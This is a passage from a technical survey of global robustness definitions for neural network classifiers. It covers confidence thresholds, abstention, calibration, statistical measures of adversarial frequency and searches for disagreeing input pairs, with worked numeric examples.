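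A small change to an input near the edge of the strip can also make the classifier abstain. In the line example, the classifier answers A at 0.76 and ⊥ at 0.75. The definition rules out a small step from A to B but permits arbitrarily small steps from A to ⊥. If a car brakes hard whenever its classifier abstains, two nearly identical images can still lead to very different behaviour. The designers therefore have to make ⊥ safe too, for instance by handing the decision to a person or another sensor.

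Leino and colleagues suggest another fallback, a slower verifier that would run only on inputs where the Lipschitz check fails. It could restore an answer wherever it proves that the original network predicts the same class throughout the ball of radius ε/2. The midpoint proof still applies because it needs only local robustness at that radius. For the classifier with scores (|x| + 0.05, 0), such a verifier would remove the entire strip.

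## Requiring agreement only where the classifier is confident

A classifier's confidence drops near a decision boundary, so low confidence can indicate doubt without an extra answer. A definition can therefore set a confidence threshold τ and require nearby inputs to get the same prediction only when confidence exceeds τ. Several definitions do this, but they differ in how they measure confidence and in whether it must exceed τ on one or both inputs.

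### One confident input or two

In 2024, Athavale and colleagues required agreement wherever at least one of two close inputs has high confidence. For a given ε and τ, their condition is

for all x and x′: ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε and conf(x) > τ implies F(x) = F(x′)

where conf(x) is the softmax confidence at x. This is the asymmetric definition, since only x has to be confident. Either member of a pair can play the part of x, so two close inputs with different classes are a violating pair if either one exceeds τ.

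In 2026, Athavale and colleagues proposed a symmetric definition, which requires agreement only if both inputs exceed the threshold:

for all x and x′: ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε, conf(x) > τ and conf(x′) > τ implies F(x) = F(x′)

In their example, a network labels a picture "dog" with 95% confidence. After a few pixels are changed, the network labels it "cat" with 60% confidence. At τ = 0.8, the two pictures violate the asymmetric definition but not the symmetric one. If the confidence in "cat" were 85%, they would violate both.

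The plain pairwise definition implies the asymmetric one, which implies the symmetric one, because each step exempts more pairs. Raising τ also exempts more pairs, so a proof at one threshold holds at every higher threshold. Thresholds below 0.5 are of little use because, where two classes meet and all others have low scores, confidence is still close to 50% at the boundary, so pairs on either side of it would not be exempt.

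At ε = 1.5 and τ = 0.75, the classifier in the line example satisfies the symmetric definition but not the asymmetric one. Its confidence exceeds 75% only when |x| > ln 3 ≈ 1.10, so confident A inputs and confident B inputs are more than 2 ln 3 ≈ 2.20 apart, which is greater than ε. The asymmetric definition fails at x = 1.1 and x′ = −0.4, which are 1.5 apart. The classifier predicts A at x with just over 75% confidence and B at x′ with 59.9% confidence.

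The least threshold at which each definition holds follows from the same geometry. For the asymmetric definition, every confident input must be more than 1.5 from the boundary, so τ must be at least the confidence at 1.5:

1 / (1 + e^(−1.5)) ≈ 0.82

For the symmetric definition, the two confident regions only have to be more than 1.5 apart, so each can begin 0.75 from the boundary:

1 / (1 + e^(−0.75)) ≈ 0.68

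On a convex domain, the midpoint argument shows that the asymmetric definition at ε implies the symmetric one at 2ε with the same τ. The converse fails if confidence rises faster on one side of the boundary. Suppose the score of class A is 10x for positive x and x for negative x, while B's score stays at 0. At τ = 0.75, the classifier is confident of A above about x = 0.11 and of B below about x = −1.10, so the symmetric definition holds for ε = 1.2. The asymmetric one fails even at ε = 0.12, because the classifier is confident of A at 0.115 and predicts B at −0.005.

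### Withholding answers below the threshold

The symmetric definition restates the definition with abstention. Let G be the classifier that outputs F(x) when conf(x) > τ and ⊥ otherwise. G outputs a class at both inputs exactly when both confidences exceed τ, so G satisfies the definition with abstention exactly when F satisfies the symmetric one.

Under the stricter asymmetric definition, whenever G answers with a class at x, F must predict that class throughout the ball of radius ε around x. Leino and colleagues proved both properties for their GloRo Nets, the stronger one at radius r and the weaker one at distance 2r. In the line example at ε = 1.5, their check abstains for |x| up to 0.75, and the confidence at |x| = 0.75 is 68%. It therefore produces the same classifier as withholding every answer whose confidence is at or below the lowest threshold that satisfies the symmetric definition.

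With more than two classes, the Lipschitz check and a confidence threshold can give different results, because only the Lipschitz check compares the top class with each other class separately. A GloRo Net is also robust by construction, whereas a confidence threshold guarantees robustness only once someone has proved that it is high enough for the network.

The equivalence also shows that the symmetric definition, which is a guarantee about G, helps only if the system behaves like G. Athavale and colleagues have in mind systems that reject answers below 80% confidence or send them to a person for inspection. A program that reads only the predicted class will treat the picture of the dog as a cat, regardless of the 60% confidence. An aircraft collision-avoidance network that must always issue one of five advisories can't withhold an answer when its confidence is low. The system's threshold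 must also match the one used in the proof. If a system accepts answers above 60% but the proof is for τ = 0.8, two close inputs can still get different accepted answers.

The symmetric definition protects a system less than the asymmetric one does, even if the system withholds low-confidence answers. If an attacker changes an input before the system sees it and the system answers confidently, the asymmetric definition guarantees that the original input had the same predicted class, whatever its confidence. The symmetric definition allows the original to have had a different class with low confidence. In the line example, the classifier satisfies the symmetric definition at ε = 1.5 and τ = 0.75, yet an attacker can move an input from −0.4 to 1.1. The system then answers A, when it would have withheld its answer at −0.4 and perhaps called a person.

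### Features that attackers can change at will

The idea of exempting doubtful predictions came to neural network verification from computer security. Athavale and colleagues credit it to *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2021), which is about classifiers that label websites or accounts as malicious or benign. Attackers can change some of the features these classifiers use at almost no cost. For example, a website that secretly mines cryptocurrency on its visitors' computers often uses a hash function from a known list, but its owner can hide this by renaming the function.

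Chen and colleagues call their condition the high-confidence property. For a chosen set of low-cost features, it requires that

for all x and x′ that differ only in low-cost features: if F labels x malicious with confidence at least τ, then F labels x′ malicious

They set τ to 0.98. The property has no ε, because an attacker can replace a low-cost feature with any value. It also protects only the malicious class, since attackers want malicious inputs to look benign and gain little from the reverse. Without the confidence condition, low-cost features could never affect the class, even in doubtful cases where they help accuracy.

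To decide which features are low-cost for a classifier of Twitter spam accounts, Chen and colleagues studied 6,125 underground-forum advertisements for accounts. On average, accounts with names of up to four characters cost $1,598, and those with longer names cost $298. They therefore treated name length as a low-cost feature only for names of five or more characters.

A stronger condition limits how far the score for "malicious" can fall when low-cost features change. At τ = 0.98, the limit is ln(0.98/0.02) ≈ 3.89. An input classified as malicious with at least 98% confidence has a score of at least 3.89, so its score after the change is still at least zero, and the classifier still labels it malicious. The condition isn't necessary for keeping the label, because a fall from 10 to 5 exceeds the limit but leaves the label unchanged. Chen and colleagues used the stronger condition in training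 because it removed violations faster.

They also defined a redundancy property, which divides the low-cost features into groups and requires an attacker to change at least one feature in every group to overturn a confident detection. In the Twitter experiment, this had to hold for any two of four groups. One group contained the two features that count tweets, and another contained the two that measure how often tweets contain links.

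The classifiers were sets of logical rules, which a solver can check exactly. Training alternated between finding a pair of inputs that violated the property and adjusting the rules to remove the violation. For the high-confidence property, the attacker could change any one low-cost feature of a Twitter account. The resulting classifier caught 86.1% of spam accounts with a false-positive rate of 2.6%. An ordinary tree-based classifier without this property caught 87.0% with a false-positive rate of 2.3%. Accuracy fell only slightly, but the median training time on these data rose from about a minute to 29 hours.

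A classifier can also satisfy the property by ignoring the relevant features. One tree-based model for cryptocurrency mining did so without special training because it didn't use the hash-function feature. Its guarantee is valid but doesn't depend on the confidence threshold.

### The smallest gap that prevents a change of class

Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen turn the problem around. They fix the perturbation and look for the lowest confidence at which it can no longer change the class. Their measure of confidence is the gap between the top score and the next. For a class c, a perturbation and a gap g, the condition is

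for every input x of class c with a gap of at least g, and every permitted perturbation of x: the perturbed input also gets class c

The smallest such g is the minimal globally robust bound for c. Like the asymmetric definition, the condition requires confidence only at the original input. In the line example, if the perturbation shifts x by up to 1.5, the bound for class A is 1.5, ignoring the tie at 0. A gap of 1.5 corresponds to a softmax confidence of 82%, which is the lowest threshold found above for the asymmetric definition.

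With n classes and a gap of g, the softmax confidence lies between

1 / (1 + (n − 1)e^(−g)) and 1 / (1 + e^(−g))

For ten classes and a gap of 1.10, the softmax confidence can be anywhere from 25% to 75%. But a confidence above τ guarantees a gap above ln(τ/(1 − τ)), because the runner-up's softmax value is at most 1 minus the winner's. So if the bound for every class is at most ln(τ/(1 − τ)) when each input entry can change by up to ε, the classifier satisfies the asymmetric definition at ε and τ, and therefore the symmetric one. The converse can fail because, with many classes, an input may have a large gap but a low softmax confidence, so only the gap-based condition applies to it.

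Besides brightness and rotation, Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen cover changes in contrast, shifts, patches of altered pixels, and occlusion, which blackens a square of the image. Occlusion works in only one direction because it can't restore the pixels it removed. A classifier that ignores a square is unaffected by occlusion there, so its bound is essentially zero even if it uses many classes. Such a classifier is an exception to their statement that no non-trivial classifier can meet the plain requirement under a non-trivial perturbation.

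A designer may accept that the classifier labels a perturbed image of a dog as a cat, but not as a truck. The targeted version therefore requires only that the perturbed input does not get one particular class. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen computed such bounds for a digit classifier when a black square of 5 by 5 pixels covers part of the centre. If the classifier labels an image 5 with a gap above 2, adding the square can't change the label to 4. The gap must exceed 13 to rule out a change to 0. The untargeted bound is the largest of the targeted ones.

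### Multiplying the scores by ten

All of these thresholds depend on the scale of the scores. Multiplying both scores in the line example by 10 changes no prediction, but confidence now passes 75% at |x| ≈ 0.11, so the confident regions are 0.22 apart. The symmetric definition then fails at ε = 1.5 and τ = 0.75. For example, the classifier is 88% confident of A at 0.2 and 88% confident of B at −0.2. The smallest τ that satisfies the definition at this ε rises from 0.68 to about 0.9994.

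Dividing the scores by 10 has the opposite effect. If the inputs range from −10 to 10, the confidence never exceeds 73%. Both definitions then hold at τ = 0.75 for every ε, because no prediction is confident enough for the requirement to apply. A developer could therefore pass the test just by shrinking the scores.

Rescaling also has a legitimate use. Temperature scaling, a common way to correct a network's confidence, divides all scores by one number fitted to labelled data. If a robustness proof was made before this step, its confidence threshold τ has to be converted, which is easy with two classes. For example, if the scores are divided by 2, a proof at τ = 0.75 becomes a proof at τ = 0.634.

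With three classes, there may be no new threshold that covers the same inputs after the scores are multiplied by a constant. For example, the scores (2, 1, 1) and (2, 1.5, −5) give confidences of 57.6% and 62.2%, so a threshold of 60% covers only the second input. Multiplying the scores by 10 raises the confidences to 99.99% and 99.3%, so any threshold that covers the second input now also covers the first.

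The minimal bound and the largest gap that the network can reach both grow in proportion to the scores, so Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen report the bound as a percentage of that gap. Rescaling the scores doesn't change this percentage. The largest gap ranged from 3.3 to 147 across their networks, so a bound of 3 would exempt nearly everything on the network with the smallest value and very little on the network with the largest.

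### Guarantees that cover no input

A proof gives no information about the classifier's behaviour if no input in the domain reaches the confidence threshold. Athavale and colleagues acknowledge that a network with low confidence can pass for this reason, and add that such a network is undesirable anyway, even if it is accurate. But someone who has only the result of the proof still can't tell whether any input reaches the threshold.

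One of their own results may hold only because no input reaches the confidence threshold. A network that rates credit risk had violating pairs at thresholds below 0.7, so it predicts both of its classes. Above 0.75, they describe it as "globally robust for all input distances". If those distances span the whole domain, any input with confidence above 75% would have to share its class with every other input. Since both classes occur, no input could then exceed 75%. They tested distances only up to 1.0, and whether this spans the domain depends on the scale of the features. In general, a guarantee that still holds as ε grows to the size of the domain is a warning sign that no input may reach the threshold.

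The opposite extreme is also uninformative. According to the same paper, two networks that predict income and bar-exam results are robust at confidence values above 0.5. Both have two classes, so their confidence is always above 0.5 unless the scores tie. Taken literally, the result is therefore equivalent to the plain pairwise definition, which means that each network gives only one answer on any connected part of its domain.

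The direct remedy is to find a witness, an input whose confidence exceeds τ. In 2026, Athavale and colleagues had their verifier test the centres of the regions it analysed. It found witnesses for every network except the one from ACAS Xu, the aircraft collision-avoidance system. The researchers kept the ACAS Xu results because the network is a standard benchmark, and they list the uncertainty as a limitation. The missing witness doesn't prove that the guarantee is empty, since one could lie away from the centres. But until someone finds one, the proofs for thresholds from 0.6 to 0.99 don't show that the network classifies any pair of inputs consistently.

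The symmetric definition can fail only if the classifier is confident on inputs in at least two classes. If the inputs in the line example range from −1 to 10, the classifier is often more than 75% confident of A but never of B. The symmetric definition then holds at τ = 0.75 for every ε, because no two confident inputs get different predictions. The asymmetric definition still fails for the pair 1.1 and −0.4.

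Computing the highest confidence a classifier can reach shows whether any input can meet a given threshold. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen compute this maximum for the gap, and they also report the largest gap on any image in the data set. On one of their convolutional MNIST networks, the most confident images reach 42% of the largest possible gap. The table gives the minimal bound on the same scale. All figures are averages over classes.

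| Perturbation | Minimal bound, % of largest possible gap |
|---|---|
| Black 5 × 5 square in a corner | 2 |
| Black 5 × 5 square near the centre | 18–19 |
| Each pixel changed by up to 0.05 | 25 |
| Any change within a 9 × 9 square near the centre | 61 |
| Rotation by 10° | 79 |
| Shift by one to three pixels each way | 99 |

Going by these averages, the first three guarantees cover at least the most confident real images, while the last three cover none. The bound for shifts is almost the largest possible, so it exempts nearly every input.

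Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen find the high bounds for small shifts and rotations counterintuitive. The bounds are probably high because the domain includes images of pure noise, and a single noise image that the network classifies very confidently can raise the bound if it changes class. When they shifted the 70,000 images of the data set instead, the largest confidence gap among those that changed class was only 25% of the maximum. The network is therefore much more stable on real digits than one would expect from a bound of 99%.

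### Confidence far from the training data

Confidence thresholds make sense only if confident predictions are usually right. A network is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence are correct. The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error, which is the gap between average confidence and accuracy within groups of predictions with similar confidence, averaged over the groups and weighted by their size.

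A proof of robustness can be valid even if the network is poorly calibrated, but it is less useful then, because the network can be confident, robust and wrong throughout a large region.

ReLU networks normally have such regions. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) showed that these networks are almost always highly confident on inputs far from their training data. This happens because a ReLU network is made of linear pieces. As one multiplies an input by ever larger numbers, the network's units eventually stop switching on and off, and every score becomes a linear function of the multiplier. One score usually grows fastest, so the gap between it and the others keeps growing and the softmax confidence approaches 100%. In the line example, the confidence exceeds 99.99% at x = 10, even if no training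 input was above 3.

Training can reduce this effect. Hein and colleagues trained image classifiers to have low confidence far from the data, with little loss of accuracy. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds an extra class and proves that, far from the data, a ReLU network's confidence in this class dominates its confidence in the original classes. *Optimal Transport-Induced Samples against Out-of-Distribution Overconfidence* (2026) generates ambiguous inputs and trains the network to spread its confidence evenly over the classes on them. If such training works, it should make the confidence-based definitions easier to satisfy, because unfamiliar inputs would fall below the threshold.

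Less extreme changes in the data also worsen calibration. *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026) reports calibration errors above 55% for uncorrected networks trained on ImageNet photographs and tested on sketches. Its correction often brought the error below 15%. Temperature scaling helps less when it is fitted only to ordinary data. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which tested models for satellite images, found that it barely changed one model's calibration error under heavy cloud (0.400 before, 0.403 after).

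*Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) found that the calibration of current image models stayed stable on shifted versions of ImageNet, while older models' calibration got worse. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) cites earlier work finding that larger models and training sets tended to improve calibration on unfamiliar data. These findings are encouraging for confidence filters in general, but they are weak evidence about networks with proven global robustness, because the largest network that Athavale and colleagues verified has only 500 ReLU units, far fewer than any current image model.

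Chen and colleagues argue that security classifiers need global properties because attackers and their methods keep changing, so figures measured on a test set go out of date. A proof over the whole domain still holds after such a change, but the share of inputs above the confidence threshold and the accuracy of the predictions on them may change. A system that relies on a threshold therefore has to keep measuring both on the inputs it receives.

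## Measuring how often nearby inputs disagree

Definitions with a confidence threshold exclude predictions below it and allow no violations among the rest. Other definitions cover every prediction and measure how often violations occur, which requires a probability distribution over inputs. The measured frequency also depends on whether each input's neighbour is drawn at random too or is the worst one within ε.

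### A random neighbour and the worst neighbour

In one example, each image has 784 pixels, with each pixel's brightness drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. A classifier labels an image "bright" if its mean brightness exceeds 0.5 and "dark" otherwise. The distance is L∞, with ε = 0.01.

One pixel has a standard deviation of 1/√12 ≈ 0.289. The mean of 784 pixels has a standard deviation √784 = 28 times smaller, about 0.0103, and is approximately normally distributed.

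An image has a disagreeing neighbour if a permitted change can move its mean across 0.5. The mean can move by at most 0.01, which happens when every pixel moves by 0.01 in the same direction. About 67% of images have a mean close enough to 0.5 for this, within 0.01/0.0103 ≈ 0.97 standard deviations.

Now choose the neighbour at random by changing each pixel by an independent amount between −0.01 and 0.01. Most of these changes cancel out. The resulting change in the mean has a standard deviation of (0.01/√3)/28 ≈ 0.000206 and an average size of about 0.000165. The class changes only if the image's mean lies in the short interval that this change crosses. Near 0.5 the mean has a probability density of 1/(0.0103 × √(2π)) ≈ 38.7, so the probability is

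38.7 × 0.000165 ≈ 0.0064, or about 0.6%

Neither figure is corrected for pixels near 0 or 1, which can't always move by the full amount. They describe the same classifier on the same images, but one is about a hundred times the other. With four times as many pixels, random neighbours would still disagree 0.6% of the time, but the share of images with at least one disagreeing neighbour would rise to 95%.

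### Random inputs, worst-case neighbours

Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints*, draw only the input at random. They use its local robustness radius, the distance to the nearest input with a different class, to define two statistics:

adversarial frequency = the probability that the radius is at most ε

adversarial severity = the average radius among inputs whose radius is at most ε

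The frequency is the risk that Diochnos and colleagues call prediction change. A smaller severity is worse, despite the name, because the adversarial examples are closer to the inputs. In the brightness example, the frequency is 67% and the severity is about 0.0046. In the line example, with inputs spread evenly from −10 to 10 and ε = 0.2, the frequency is 2% and the severity is 0.1.

Computing exact radii was too slow, so Bastani and colleagues estimated them by searching only the region around each input where the network is linear. This search can miss the nearest adversarial example, which makes the estimated frequency too low. They compared their search with an older one on an MNIST network at ε = 20/255 (about 0.078), before and after two rounds of retraining on adversarial examples.

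| Network | Frequency, older search | Frequency, new search |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.32% | 7.15% |
| Retrained on the older search's examples | 0.99% | 6.97% |
| Retrained on the new search's examples | 1.12% | 5.03% |

Retraining on the older search's examples cut the frequency by a quarter when measured with that search, but hardly at all when measured with the new one. A third method, which takes a single step in a direction computed from the network's gradient, found one adversarial example among 10,000 test images. A low measured frequency may therefore only reflect a weak search.

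In *Global Robustness Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*, Ruan, Wu and colleagues (2018) define global robustness as the average radius over a test set. Again, the input is random and the neighbour is worst-case. They measure distance by the number of pixels that differ, regardless of how much each one changes. Their tool tests changes to every single pixel, then to every pair, and so on. This raises a lower bound on the radius, and the adversarial examples the tool finds give an upper bound. For an MNIST network with images reduced to 196 pixels, the average radius was 2.1 pixels. The amount of computation rises steeply, since a 784-pixel image has 306,936 pairs of pixels and about 80 million triples. On a network for full-size images, they stopped at pairs.

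An average can hide fragile inputs. In the line example, the inputs −1, 0.5 and 3 have an average radius of 1.5, and so do 0.05, −0.05 and 4.4. At ε = 0.2, none of the first three inputs has a disagreeing neighbour, but 0.05 and −0.05 both do.

The remedy is to report all the radii. Bosman, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, used a verifier to compute them for 12 MNIST networks, on up to 100 training and 100 test images each. They included only images that the network classified correctly. The share of radii at or below ε estimates the adversarial frequency for such images, so one curve gives the frequency at every ε. It also shows when a comparison between networks depends on the choice of ε:

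| Network | Robust at ε = 0.012 | Robust at ε = 0.04 |
|---|---|---|
| net | 100% | 49% |
| relu_4_1024 | 93% | 66% |

For 11 of the 12 networks, a statistical test did not reject the hypothesis that the radii follow a log-normal distribution, meaning that their logarithms are normally distributed. Bosman and colleagues suggest that this could let researchers draw conclusions about unseen inputs without verifying many of them. That seems risky for the smallest radii, which matter most, because a sample of 100 images contains few of them. If inputs are spread continuously across a boundary, as in the line example, the share within a small distance r of it is proportional to r. Under a log-normal distribution, far fewer inputs would be that close. For most of the networks trained against adversarial examples, the radii didn't fit a log-normal distribution.

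Verification was also slow, taking about three and a half hours of processor time on average to find one radius on the MNIST networks. For some CIFAR-10 and traffic-sign networks, it was too slow to give precise distributions. *Tubular Neighbourhoods of Pfaffian Sets and Applications to Neural Networks* (2026) instead derives mathematical bounds on the probability that a random input lies near a decision boundary. The bounds also include ties between scores that are not the highest, so they can overstate the risk.

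### Random inputs, random neighbours

A tester can also draw both inputs at random. *Robustness of Neural Networks* draws two inputs independently from the distribution expected in use and considers only pairs at most ε apart. The scores must satisfy a Lipschitz condition with a chosen constant K on at least a share 1 − p of these pairs:

Pr( ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ K‖x − x′‖, given ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε ) ≥ 1 − p

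No part of this is worst-case. The paper argues that without an attacker, a violation matters only if both inputs are likely to occur. The condition limits scores rather than classes, so the line example satisfies it for K = 1 and p = 0, even though its class changes at 0.

Naive sampling won't find such pairs of images in practice. Two random images from the brightness example have a probability of about 10⁻¹³³⁴ of being within 0.01 of each other in every pixel. The paper therefore proposes computing regions that contain all the violating pairs, then sampling inside them and correcting for the uneven sampling, but it reports no experiments.

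Disagreement can be estimated by drawing an input and then a random point in the ball around it. *gRoMA* (Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz, 2023) does this separately for each class. Its score for a class is the probability that the class's softmax value changes by less than η between a random image of that class and a random neighbour. The tool draws images from a labelled set and keeps those that the network classifies correctly. It then samples points around each image, fits a normal distribution to the results to estimate a local probability, and averages these probabilities over the images.

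Levy and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 network with about 800,000 parameters, using 100 images per class, ε = 0.04 and η = 0.07. Testing each class took less than 21 minutes. The scores ranged from 99.52% for cats and ships to 99.91% for aeroplanes. The aeroplane images all showed the Airbus A320-200, which also appears in the training data, so the 99.91% score doesn't apply to aeroplanes in general.

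They report that the error exceeds 5 percentage points with a probability of at most 0.16%. But a margin of 5 points can't establish a ranking of classes whose scores differ by at most 0.39 points. The error bound also rests on an assumption. It uses Hoeffding's inequality, under which the average of n independent values between a and b misses the true mean by t or more with a probability of at most

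2 × e^(−2nt² / (b − a)²)

Local probabilities can range from 0 to 1. With that range, n = 100 and t = 0.05, the formula gives a bound of 1.2, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1. Levy and colleagues got a small value by assuming that the local probabilities stay within five standard deviations of their average. A few very fragile images could violate this assumption. Without the assumption, 738 images per class would be enough for 95% confidence.

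*Bounding the Black Box* (2026) proposes gRoMA for certifying AI systems under regulation and describes its error margin as guaranteed. The margin holds only with high probability, and only if the sampled images represent those the system receives in use. Even an exact score could mislead a regulator who is worried about attacks. In the brightness example, 99.4% of random neighbours agree, but an attacker could fool the classifier on 67% of images.

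### Counting very rare disagreements

*Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) connects the two kinds of measure with a tolerance t. An input counts as robust if at most a fraction t of its neighbours get a different prediction, and the measure is the share of inputs that are robust. Lowering t towards 0 brings the measure closer to the worst case.

The test used a network that recognises handwritten characters, on images from a program that generates them. The table also gives the corresponding shares for the brightness example, calculated with the same normal approximation as before.

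| Tolerance t | Robust characters | Robust images, brightness example |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | 95.0% | 93% |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 86.4% | 90% |
| 10⁻¹⁵ | 73.5% | 87% |
| 0 | not measured | 33% |

For about a fifth of the characters, the share of neighbours that disagree is between 10⁻¹⁵ and 10⁻⁵. Ordinary sampling would almost never find the rarest of these disagreements. When Li and colleagues tried it with 100,000 neighbours per image, it covered only 25 images in two hours and gave no estimate at the two lower tolerances.

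*A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (2018) had adapted multi-level splitting, a statistical method for rare events, to neural networks. The method starts with random neighbours and keeps, say, the 10% closest to changing class. It then makes varied copies of these that are at least as close, and repeats the selection until the copies change class. If this takes ten rounds, the share of disagreeing neighbours is about 10⁻¹⁰. Li and colleagues ran this method on 60 of their 800 images and used a regression to predict the shares for the rest.

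Computing the exact share of disagreeing neighbours is harder than finding one. *ε-weakened Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) shows that deciding whether this share is below a given limit is PP-complete. Such problems are at least as hard as NP-complete ones, for which no efficient algorithm is known. Sampling can estimate the share instead, with a small chance of error. *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks* (2020) estimated it around individual inputs of large networks within an hour, including cases where ordinary verifiers returned no result.

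### What a clean sample shows

Suppose a tester makes 3,000 independent draws and finds no violation. If violations occur at a rate p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰, which is about 4.97% for p = 0.001 and smaller for higher rates. The tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.1%. For n draws with no violations, the limit is roughly 3/n, regardless of the number of pixels or the size of the network.

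How the tester checks each draw determines which rate this result limits. If the tester compares each drawn input with one random neighbour, the result limits the share of random pairs that disagree. If a verifier proves each drawn input locally robust, it limits the adversarial frequency. If an attack fails on each drawn input, it limits only that attack's success rate. In the brightness example, about 19 of 3,000 random pairs would disagree, whereas a verifier would find about 2,000 images with a disagreeing neighbour.

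The calculation also assumes that the tester fixed ε, and any confidence threshold, before seeing the results. *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification* (Blohm, Indri and colleagues, 2025) removes this restriction. It relaxes the asymmetric confidence-based definition by requiring only that few of the inputs with confidence above a threshold τ have a differently classified neighbour within ε. One sample gives a guarantee for every combination of ε and τ at which it contains no violation, provided that enough inputs have confidence above τ.

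This flexibility requires more data. For a rate of 0.1% at 95% confidence, the formula gives about 77,600 inputs instead of 3,000. The 0.1% is the share of all inputs that are both confident and not robust, so if only a tenth of inputs have confidence above τ, up to 1% of those could still have a disagreeing neighbour. Like the simpler limit, the guarantee is only as reliable as the method used to check each input.

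*Get Global Guarantees* (2025) argues that certified accuracy, which a test set only estimates, is probabilistic too, even though each certificate is a proof.

### Attackers, correlated noise and new inputs

The main advantage of these measures is that they work on networks far too large for a proof over the whole domain. Testing random neighbours requires running the network, but not access to its weights. A useful classifier can also score well despite having decision boundaries, if few inputs lie near them. For a system that faces only random disturbances, the expected number of failures may be what an engineer needs to know. That number depends on both the failure rate and how heavily people use the system. At a failure rate of 0.1%, a classifier that handles a million images a day would fail about a thousand times a day.

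Adversarial frequency is the relevant measure against an attacker who can alter each input by up to ε, because the attacker chooses the neighbour rather than drawing it at random. The measure is valid only if the original inputs come from the measured distribution. This condition fails when a spammer designs an account from scratch, because the spammer then chooses the original input too.

Random neighbours can also be a poor model of ordinary disturbances. A passing cloud or a different grip on the camera changes many pixels together, while gRoMA and similar tools usually change each pixel independently. In the brightness example, raising every pixel by 0.01 switches about 33% of images from "dark" to "bright", while independent noise changes the class of only 0.6%.

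The distribution from which inputs are drawn matters as much. Li and colleagues used a program that generates characters rather than choosing pixels uniformly at random, because most images made that way are meaningless. Their result therefore depends on how closely the generated characters resemble handwritten ones.

If the input distribution changes after the test, but no set of inputs becomes more than c times as likely, the rate can grow by at most a factor of c. In the earlier line example, the sensor change narrows the inputs from an even spread between −10 and 10 to values between −0.5 and 0.5, which makes those values 20 times as likely. The adversarial frequency at ε = 0.2 then rises from 2% to 40%, the most that this factor allows.

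## Searching for a pair that disagrees

Estimating how often nearby inputs disagree takes many inputs, but a single violating pair shows that a classifier fails any definition that allows none. Under the plain pairwise definition, the midpoint search described earlier easily finds such a pair on a convex domain, because it always keeps a half whose ends have different classes. If the midpoint gets a third class, the search can keep either half. Each halving takes one run of the classifier, so a search that starts from two inputs at distance d takes log₂(d/ε) runs, rounded up.

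In the line example, −4 gets class B and 4 gets class A. With ε = 0.1, seven halvings are enough because they reduce the distance from 8 to 8/128 = 0.0625. The first midpoint is 0, where the scores tie. The search ends with the pair 0 and 0.0625 if the tie goes to B, or −0.0625 and 0 if it goes to A.

Under the L∞ distance, extra pixels don't make the search longer. Two greyscale images are at most 1 apart, however many pixels they have, so four halvings bring them within 0.1. The L2 distance between two images of 784 pixels can be as large as 28, which takes nine halvings to bring within 0.1.

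### What an easy pair is worth

A pair found by repeatedly halving the segment between two inputs shows only that a decision boundary lies between those inputs, which the tester already knew because the classifier put them in different classes. The pair may also be ambiguous to people. For example, halving the segment between a handwritten 4 and a handwritten 9 produces blends of the two digits, and people may disagree about which digit the last two blends are.

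Afzal, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks*, measured how often adversarial examples around real images are false positives. They ran a leading verifier on networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10. A counterexample was a false positive if an expert would also accept the network's new answer, such as 6 for a badly drawn 0 that resembles a 6. Since no expert could label thousands of images, they used 9 other networks (13 for CIFAR-10) in place of an expert. An answer was acceptable if at least 3 of these networks (4 for CIFAR-10) gave it.

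On one MNIST network at ε = 0.03, this test marked 48 of 695 counterexamples (6.9%) as false positives. The researchers then inspected all 695, rejecting some of the false positives marked by the group of networks and adding others. By their counts, 79 were false positives, which is 11.4% (the paper gives 12.86%). For one CIFAR-10 network, inspection raised the share from 2.0% to 5.7%. The group missed more than half of the ambiguous cases for both networks.

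Afzal and colleagues also had the verifier look only for answers the group had not accepted for the original image. On the same MNIST network, it still found counterexamples for 682 images and proved that 13 more images had none. So most images with an ambiguous counterexample also had a clearer one nearby, but the verifier had found the ambiguous one first.

A different test compares each violation with the training data. Chandra, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models*, studied classifiers that add up the outputs of many decision trees, each of which compares features with fixed thresholds. They called a violation anticipated if two training inputs within ε of the tested input had different labels, because a boundary is expected there. On one model, a verifier found 258 violations around 2,200 test inputs. Of these, 35 were anticipated, 137 were not,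 and 86 had too little training data nearby to tell. Across models, the anticipated share ranged from none of 461 violations to all of 784.

Chandra and colleagues therefore search for three inputs instead of two. A glitch is a small range of one feature in which the class changes and then changes back while all other features stay fixed. In their example, a college admissions model rejects applicants with grades of 8.6 and 8.7 but accepts one with 8.65. The line example has no glitches because its class changes only once, so a useful classifier can pass this test. Not every glitch is an error, since the correct class might apply only in a narrow range. However, three oncologists confirmed that a glitch in a breast-cancer model was an anomaly.

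The search tool has to find all three inputs itself. It encodes the model three times, once per input, with yes-or-no variables for the outcomes of the threshold comparisons, and passes the problem to an optimisation program. Deciding whether a glitch of a given size exists is NP-complete, even for trees four levels deep. The tool still found glitches in almost every model tested, and when it ran out of time it could usually return the largest glitch it had found.

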